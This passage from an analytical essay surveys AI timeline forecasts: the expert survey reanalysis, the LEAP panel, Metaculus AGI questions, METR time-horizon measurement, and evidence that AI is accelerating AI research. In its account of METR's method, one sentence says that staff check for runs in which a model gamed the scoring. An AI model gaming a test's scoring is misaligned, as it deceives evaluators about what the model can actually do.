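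He tried curves that pass through all three points, other standard families of curves, and a better measure of fit, and the combined result barely changed. He says he does not fully understand why. Part of the explanation is probably that the survey averages probabilities, not odds. The difference between 90% and 99.98% is large in odds but only ten percentage points in probability, and in a sample of 1,714 people, one error of that size moves the average by less than a hundredth of a point. Shifting the average noticeably would take many errors in the same direction. Also, in the examples he shows, the point the curve misses is never the 50% one. The raw answers can be used to check the result without fitting curves. In the fixed-years format, the mean probability was 34.7% at 20 years and 54.6% at 40, and a straight line between them reaches 50% at about 35 years, compared with 34 from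 the gamma curves.

The decision to combine HLMI and FAOL is therefore the one that matters for the headline date, and Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in it. He argues that the definitions are so similar that the answers should agree, so he treats the two questions as two framings of one. He also expects that if the survey publishes two dates, people will pick one. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey's 2024 preprint, he found that seven reported a date. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues also follow only HLMI, from 2061 to 2047, when they trace how survey dates have moved.

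The 2073 date combines answers to two questions, and no respondent was asked the combined question. If respondents understood "every task" and "every occupation" as different events, the average isn't a forecast for either one. Such a large effect from wording could also mean that the researchers surveyed have no stable opinion to report. Adamczewski concedes that this is a fair philosophical point, but replies that the original analysis had already merged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree. That is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the two questions should count equally. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL one, and he repeated answers from the smaller group to give both the same weight. Weighting by respondents would have produced an earlier year.

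### What a single year hides

A single date doesn't show how widely the respondents disagree. In Adamczewski's combined data, a quarter of the researchers thought automation by 2048 was less than 1% likely, and another quarter thought it was more than 60% likely. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ranged from 25% to 100%.

Some of that spread exists because the combined data mix both definitions and both question formats, but most of it would remain if everyone had received identical wording. Among respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the answers in the first table ranged from 4% to 75%, even with the most extreme 30% of respondents left out.

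Earlier charts of the survey made this easy to miss. They showed a few randomly chosen individual curves and a narrow band around the average, the 95% confidence interval. The band shows how precisely the survey has measured the average, so it shrinks as more people respond, even if they disagree just as much. Grace and colleagues warn that the band is thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample grew, not because opinions converged. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Adamczewski shades the middle half of respondents instead, the change he is most confident in.

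A single year also doesn't show how spread out the forecast is. The HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Someone planning for the 2030s needs the 20% date more than the headline 50% date. Adamczewski therefore recommends always quoting two points. In his short version, experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) that it will be by 2103. He admits that even "the median expert thinks" would be a simplification, since respondents weren't asked about either year.

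The 20% and 80% years are more informative together than a single year, but they depend on the step he trusts least. On the rough figures above, switching from the median back to the mean would move the combined 50% year by less than a decade, but it would bring the 20% year forward to about 2037 and push the 80% year beyond 2110. A reader who takes "2048 to 2103" as the researchers' range will think them more certain than the mean would suggest, so it would be better to quote the spread between respondents as well.

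Adamczewski reported that AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds. Portfolio still gives separate dates for HLMI (2042) and FAOL (2098) in the newest round, so his combined year has not replaced them as the headline. These two dates don't show whether the answers were still averaged using the mean. Switching to the median hardly changed either 50% year in the 2023 data, so a switch is unlikely to explain the 18-year drop in the FAOL date since then. It could partly explain the smaller, five-year drop in the HLMI date.

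## What do forecasting panels and public platforms expect?

Experts on LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, expect AGI around the middle of the century. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting platform open to anyone, expect it in the early 2030s, but under a different definition. LEAP asks the same few hundred people a handful of questions about once a month and rewards accurate answers. AI Impacts instead surveys thousands of researchers at a time and pays them the same however well they forecast.

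### Who is on the panel

The institute recruits experts policymakers would be likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 of them took part in the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The superforecasters come from Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of people with excellent records, mostly from a geopolitical forecasting tournament run for US intelligence agencies.

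Each survey has five or six questions, with background figures and rules for settling the answer. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. The accuracy prizes use a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by stating their true beliefs. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90.

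The prizes can't do much to encourage accurate answers to a question about 2050, because nobody will score them for decades. Murphy and colleagues hope to address this by also asking short-range questions and checking whether the people who do well on those have different views about the long run.

LEAP, like ESPAI, has a low response rate. Of the 4,013 people on the institute's main recruitment lists, 280 had completed a survey, or about 7%. Among industry professionals the rate was 3.5%. Other panellists joined by other routes, such as a colleague's recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Both groups probably expect AGI earlier than most people do, so having too many of the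 first and too few of the second should partly cancel out.

The institute also corrects for them by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, until the sample roughly matches the invitation list on age, experience, employer and several other characteristics. After weighting, the effective altruists count for 12% and the laboratory staff for 16%. The results hardly changed, which is reassuring, although weighting can't remove the bias if the laboratory staff who reply think differently from those who don't.

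Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, few of them statistically significant. This seems to conflict with the interviews by Field and colleagues, in which company researchers took explosive progress more seriously than academics did. But only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so an average over all 76 is weak evidence of opinion inside the companies that build the most advanced systems.

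### AGI by 2050, if it comes this century

The panel's AGI forecast comes from its eighth survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel defines AGI strictly as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times what a human would cost. A system that beat nine in ten lawyers, accountants and programmers but fell short in one other desk job would not qualify, and neither would one that its developer kept for internal use. In a footnote to its post, the institute words the milestone differently, as exceeding "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That requires more skill, but respondents presumably used the detailed version.

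The institute first asked panellists for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked when they would expect this agreement if it happens. The median expert gave an 80% probability of agreement and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

To get the overall chance of AGI by a given year, multiply the two steps:

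P(AGI by year *t*) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year *t*, if before 2100)

| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional 50% year is about 2057. This later year makes LEAP comparable with forecasts that allow for AGI never arriving.

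The multiplication is only approximate because the 80% and the 50% are medians from two separate questions, and the same person need not be in the middle both times. Suppose the panel had three experts:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| **Median** | 80% | 50% | 47.5% |

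Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' overall forecasts is 47.5%. With other combinations of answers, multiplying the medians gives a figure that is too high. The institute could avoid this error by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

The range from 2039 to 2065 shows how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree with one another. Each end is also a median, so half of the experts put their own 25% year at 2039 or earlier.

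Murphy and colleagues measured both kinds of spread in the first three surveys. They fitted a curve to each person's forecast, pooled the curves and split the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean):

total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between the forecasts' means

Across the questions that let people express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from within individual forecasts and 51% from disagreement between them. If the same were true of the AGI question, counting disagreement would double the variance and widen the range by a factor of about 1.4, from 26 years to about 37. This is a rough guess, because those questions covered other subjects, such as electricity use and drug discovery.

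The written explanations from those surveys suggest why people give wide ranges. One expert wrote that it is "notoriously difficult" to predict when breakthroughs will come. Another couldn't decide whether AI is overhyped and will run out of good training data, or whether people can't accept that they are losing their place at the centre of things.

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives no earlier AGI date to compare with 2050. The question it repeated instead asked people to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Among the people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel came to expect somewhat more from AI over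 those nine months, but we can't tell from this whether its AGI date would have moved too. The next two surveys covered AI's risks, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and its benefits, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

### Agents that can do a day's work

In the eighth survey, experts also forecast that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% success in 2030, while superforecasters forecast 2028 and the public 2037. In a companion question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would manage at the same success rate by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. A new model passed the public's figure before the survey closed.

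The experts' two median forecasts are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that progress will slow to a quarter of its pace or less as soon as 2027 begins. The best model managed 1.5 hours when the survey began, so reaching 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only another one and a quarter doublings, but the experts don't expect that until 2030. That works out to one doubling every 29 to 39 months, depending on whether "2030" means the start or the end of the year.

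Superforecasters' answers imply a much milder slowdown, with a doubling every 10 to 20 months after 2026. The public's answers imply a doubling roughly every seven years.

The experts' dates imply an abrupt slowdown, probably because many experts judged each question separately and gave 2030 because it sounded reasonably soon. The medians may also come from different people, as in the AGI calculation, and some panellists may doubt that METR will still be publishing comparable results when a model reaches eight hours, but these explanations seem less likely. Of the three groups' dates, the superforecasters' 2028 is the most consistent with their own view of the near future.

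### Asking people what the panel will say

LEAP asks when most of its panellists will agree that AGI exists, which is slightly different from asking when AGI will exist. An earlier question of this kind caused a public dispute.

In the first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. Experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The report described this result as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress.

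Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a 70% or a 90% chance of winning the election, and you can't tell which from the vote share alone.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the numbers. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

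(0.23 × 0.90) + (0.77 × 0.20) = 36%

That is well above her own 23%. If the question asks for a share of votes instead, her best answer depends on how the institute scores it. Suppose she expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Under squared error, which LEAP uses, her best answer is the average, 36%. Under absolute error, it is the median, 20%. Few respondents probably worked this out while answering a question three and a half pages long. One superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread it.

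The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But it defended the format, because people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and the panel's vote gives it a definite result to score forecasts against. The institute also trusts the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's, and points out that the mistake affected none of the report's five main findings. titotal accepted much of this, but wanted the survey to ask for people's own probabilities as well. That seems right, because a question that is easy to score may not tell readers what they want to know.

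Several of the same researchers have since asked respondents directly for their own probabilities of very similar scenarios, in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The average economist put 61.4% on moderate or rapid progress by 2030, while LEAP's experts had expected 72% of panellists to choose one of those two scenarios. The surveys questioned different people at different times, so the gap can't all be due to the wording.

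Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expects less still has to choose from the three scenarios, and the label "slow" may nudge them towards higher answers. A LEAP author replied that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This partly answers the complaint, but if people disagree this much about what AI can do today, their answers about 2030 will be hard to compare.

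The AGI question avoids the worst of these problems because it asks for a probability and a year instead of a share of votes. But the answers still combine beliefs about when AGI will arrive with beliefs about when the panel will agree that it has. A panellist who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks her colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2050, while one who thinks her colleagues will declare AGI too early should answer with a year before her own AGI date. The 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100 also includes some worlds in which AGI exists but the experts still disagree about it. Nobody has measured the size of these effects. With a definition as strict as LEAP's, a delay seems more likely than a premature announcement, so the panellists' own AGI dates may be a little earlier than 2050.

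### Superforecasters before and after ChatGPT

Older superforecaster figures that still circulate are much more sceptical. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) compares the 2026 Metaculus dates with forecasts from a panel of 43 superforecasters, who gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043 and 40% by 2070. But according to *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …*, the panel, from Good Judgment, made those forecasts in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and also gave AGI a 60% chance by 2100.

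The Forecasting Research Institute ran another exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which forecasters also predicted a person's judgment, in this case when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and roughly 75% by 2100.

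In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 (80% × 50%). That is about twice the XPT figure for 2050 and more than twice what the Good Judgment panel's answers imply for the late 2040s. The superforecasters' figure for the whole century, 80%, has risen much less, so they seem to have changed their minds more about when AGI will arrive than whether it will. Only the direction of the change is reliable, because the surveys used different definitions and different people. In 2026, superforecasters were also no more sceptical about AGI than LEAP's experts.

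### Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions, and both define the milestone as a list of tests that a single system must pass. The easier one, on "weakly general" AI, requires the system to:

- pass a Turing test (hold a typed conversation that judges take for a human's) at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a chatbot contest that has since closed;
- score at least 90% on a difficult set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
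- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The harder question, on the "first general" AI system, requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and can send images and audio. The system must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. It must average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

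Users enter a curve showing how likely each date is. Metaculus averages each user's latest curve, much as Grace and colleagues averaged their respondents' curves, but gives newer forecasts more weight. If the forecasts are numbered from oldest to newest, forecast *n* gets a weight proportional to e^√*n*. *Futures of Intelligence* reports 1,800 participants. With that many forecasts, the newest 85, fewer than 5% of the total, get nearly two-thirds of the weight. The date can therefore change quickly after news, but it can also move because a different few dozen people happened to visit. Users can see the community's date before they enter their own, which may encourage copying.

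The two median dates changed as follows between August 2025 and July 2026. The February figures come from *Futures of Intelligence*, and the others come from copies of Metaculus's pages.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Months away | First general AI | Months away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 | July 2032 | 83 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | 24 | June 2033 | 91 |
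| February 2026 | February 2028 | 24 | July 2033 | 89 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 | October 2032 | 75 |

The forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later in 11 months. A forecaster who thought the event equally likely in every coming month would have moved her date by only 11 months, simply because time had passed. The extra five months are evidently because users became more pessimistic about how soon it would arrive, even as AI systems improved quickly.

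The tests may be the reason. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, which would disqualify it however good it is at mathematics. Someone also has to organise a Turing test in the style of a defunct contest and get one system to do all four tasks under the right conditions. AI companies have little reason to do this. The date may now depend more on whether anyone runs the tests than on when a system could pass them, and it's a poor guide to when AGI in any ordinary sense will arrive.

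The question on the first general AI is more informative. Its forecast date moved about a year later, then most of the way back, and ended only three months later than it started. AI models have become very good at exams and short programming problems since Metaculus opened the question in 2020, so the date would probably be earlier if the question didn't also require a robot and a two-hour conversation.

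In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues write that Metaculus's dates for "weak" and "strong" AGI have shifted from 50 years away to five. The five-year figure matches neither question well. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in less than two years and the first general system in about seven.

In July 2026, the Metaculus date for the first general AI was about 25 years earlier than the 2057 worked out above from LEAP's answers. Part of the gap comes from LEAP's broader milestone. A system could pass all four Metaculus tests and still be unable to do an accountant's job, let alone do every desk job better than most professionals. Physical work can't explain the gap, since Metaculus requires a robot and LEAP's definition leaves physical tasks out. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be especially drawn to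 these two. Nobody has asked the same group about both definitions, so it's impossible to say how much of the gap comes from each cause.

Metaculus users stake no money, so it is not a prediction market, though it is sometimes called one. In a real market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Such contracts work poorly for AGI. Someone has to rule on whether a system counts, so traders are partly betting on how the judge will rule. Their money is also tied up for years. If a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 in 14 years is worth only about 58 cents to her today, even if she is certain it will pay. Unless the market pays interest on her stake, the price will understate how likely she thinks AGI is.

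## How are arrival dates calculated from measured trends?

Trend forecasts for AI agents usually start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. METR measures the horizon and how fast it grows, but forecasters have to decide which target to use and whether the growth will last.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to complete its tasks as quickly as they can. For most of its hundred-odd tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates from experts or from its own test runs.

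METR then gives an AI model a set of tools and runs it six times on each task. Staff check for runs in which the model gamed the scoring. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, H is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half.

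Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, which makes k about 0.6, a gentle slope. The same curve would give the model a 17% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month of work, but METR has no tasks long enough to test this.

The horizon describes how hard a task is rather than how long an agent takes to do it. Agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

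METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

For models released up to March 2025, steady doubling fits the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which would eventually flatten. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like steady doubling, and small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The measurements therefore can't show when the growth will end.

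### From a horizon to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the date follows from one line of arithmetic:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. A work-month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times. At 122 days per doubling, that takes 463 days, from February 2026 to May 2027. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours would take 7.4 doublings.

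| Doubling time | Where the pace comes from | Work-month reached | Work-year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's estimate for models since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 122 days | The four months Kokotajlo assumed in April 2026 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 207 days | Close to the average pace since 2019 | April 2028 | April 2030 |

The choice of doubling time moves the work-year date by 29 months. The choice of target matters less. If two forecasters disagree tenfold about how long a horizon an AI needs, their targets are 3.3 doublings apart, which amounts to 10 months at the fastest pace and 23 at the slowest.

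The dates also depend on which model the calculation starts from. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI also released in February 2026, had a horizon of 6.5 hours, and starting from it would make every date in the table three to six months later. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add nine to 20 months, because the best 80% horizon in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, an eighth of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, and closing that gap takes three doublings.

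A September 2026 paper made a similar projection. Its more than 20 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If "months-long" means three work-months, or 500 hours, Opus 4.6 was 5.4 doublings short, and reaching that level by mid-2028 would require a doubling every 163 days. That is slower than the recent pace, so the date could still hold if research is somewhat harder than METR's tasks.

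### If AI speeds up AI research

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. If better systems make research go faster, each doubling could take less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes D days and each later one takes 10% less. The time for n doublings is then

D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, with D starting at 122 days and 7.4 doublings to go, the total falls from 900 days to 659, and the work-year date moves from July 2028 to about November 2027. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, perhaps because growth in computing power slows, the date moves to July 2029.

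With these shrinking doubling times, an infinite number of doublings would take only 1,220 days, so the horizon would become infinite in June 2029. No real system will follow the curve that far, but its shape explains why forecasters who assume it worry less about the exact target. On this curve, raising the target tenfold, from one work-year to ten, delays the arrival date by less than six months.

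The best evidence that such a loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main conclusion, that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

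The estimate comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR is confident that Anthropic did not start scaling up its training runs any faster, which counts against more computing power as an alternative explanation. METR also saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration.

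Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had also estimated a speed-up in its own system cards, the safety reports published with its models. The estimate was at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model. Adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9 times. He says that without any unreleased models, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

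It is much less certain how much of this reflects a feedback loop. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across all reasonable ways of doing the analysis. The 80% share is a guess, and METR thinks causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

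These uncertainties multiply. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in the 1.9 estimate, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). With the 1.4 estimate, the same calculation gives only about 1.3. Both results are above one, so they support some feedback, but a forecast based on the first will give a much earlier date than one based on the second.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's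 research but said it's hard to tell by how much.

Staff who use Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it makes them about 12 times as productive on average. If so, it's odd that the pace of progress has only doubled. Either people greatly overestimate how much AI helps them, or research depends heavily on steps that a faster researcher can't speed up, such as the time experiments take to run. In the second case, the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research would be weaker than the survey answers suggest.

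The most direct challenge comes from the writer Ramez Naam. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 about tasks their own staff gave to AI. OpenAI's systems succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam's allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests, and Google's only on tasks of nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmark scores give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies.

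A fixed gap of a factor of 33 would only delay the dates by about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. Part of the gap may also come from how human working time is measured. METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Removing a factor of ten leaves a gap of about three, close to the factor of two or three that Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates between METR's tasks and typical internal work at AI companies.

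Naam's claim that the gap is growing is more serious, because a widening gap would invalidate the extrapolation. Redwood Research doesn't think the gap is growing rapidly. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to show who is right, especially as staff may give better models harder tasks, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improve.

### The AI Futures Project's model

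Before time horizons, the best-known trend forecast used computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. She then projected when somebody could afford that much computation, and her median date was about 2050.

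Cotra was roughly right about spending and hardware prices. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the later estimate is nearer 200%. Over ten years, the same hardware becomes 14 times as effective at 30% a year and 59,000 times as effective at 200%. An error that large in a growth rate can matter more than almost any error in the target.

The AI Futures Project's model also projects "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, but it uses measurements of AI systems instead of biology. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which AI matters more to an AI company's programming than all its human engineers do. The early version calculated the effective compute needed to reach this milestone from METR's time horizon alone.

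In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project reports two main changes in Kokotajlo's assumptions. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and he cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. He made the second change because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

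Going from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to a 2,000-hour horizon at 80% success takes 10.4 doublings. At a constant four months each, that horizon would arrive in autumn 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. Most of the difference presumably comes from his assumption that doublings will get faster. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in the earlier example, the date happens to be June 2028. Lifland used a similar present doubling time, 4.5 months, but got a date two years later than Kokotajlo's. When asked why, the AI Futures Project said that, apart from the model's explicit parameters, the biggest difference was probably in the two forecasters' intuitions about how soon progress in coding agents would lead to full automation.

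In August 2026 the project added two methods, because it considered the time horizon a weak guide to the Automated Coder. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does. The AI Futures Project now prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model tracks the uplift minus 1:

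time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of five months. The extra speed (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

This method makes the target easier to choose, but the present value is hard to measure. Anthropic staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, gives spring 2030, more than two and a half years later.

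The third method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. This agreement should count for less than agreement between three separate studies, because the same people chose the parameters for each method and all three feed into one model of how effective compute grows. According to the project, its members tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, though Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results. The members' overall forecasts in August were only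 slightly earlier than in April.

### A three-year jump in November

METR's findings at Anthropic changed those forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put even odds on it arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

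They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. For the superhuman researcher, they compared several calculations:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher by |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
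| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The project's model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The February date needs the most caution. The project's model produces thousands of possible futures, and even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% had AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more by November 2026. To get the new date, the forecasters kept only the futures that matched METR's estimate. This treats 1.7 as certain, but METR's range is wide, and part of the apparent speed-up may be measurement error. Futures with a smaller speed-up, which were far more likely under the model, should keep some weight. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

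A more basic problem is that the model gave the actual result less than a 4% chance, which suggests that something in the model is wrong. The forecasters say they haven't worked out what. The simpler calculations avoid the filter, but most still use data from Anthropic, so they aren't independent confirmation. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

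### From software tasks to AGI

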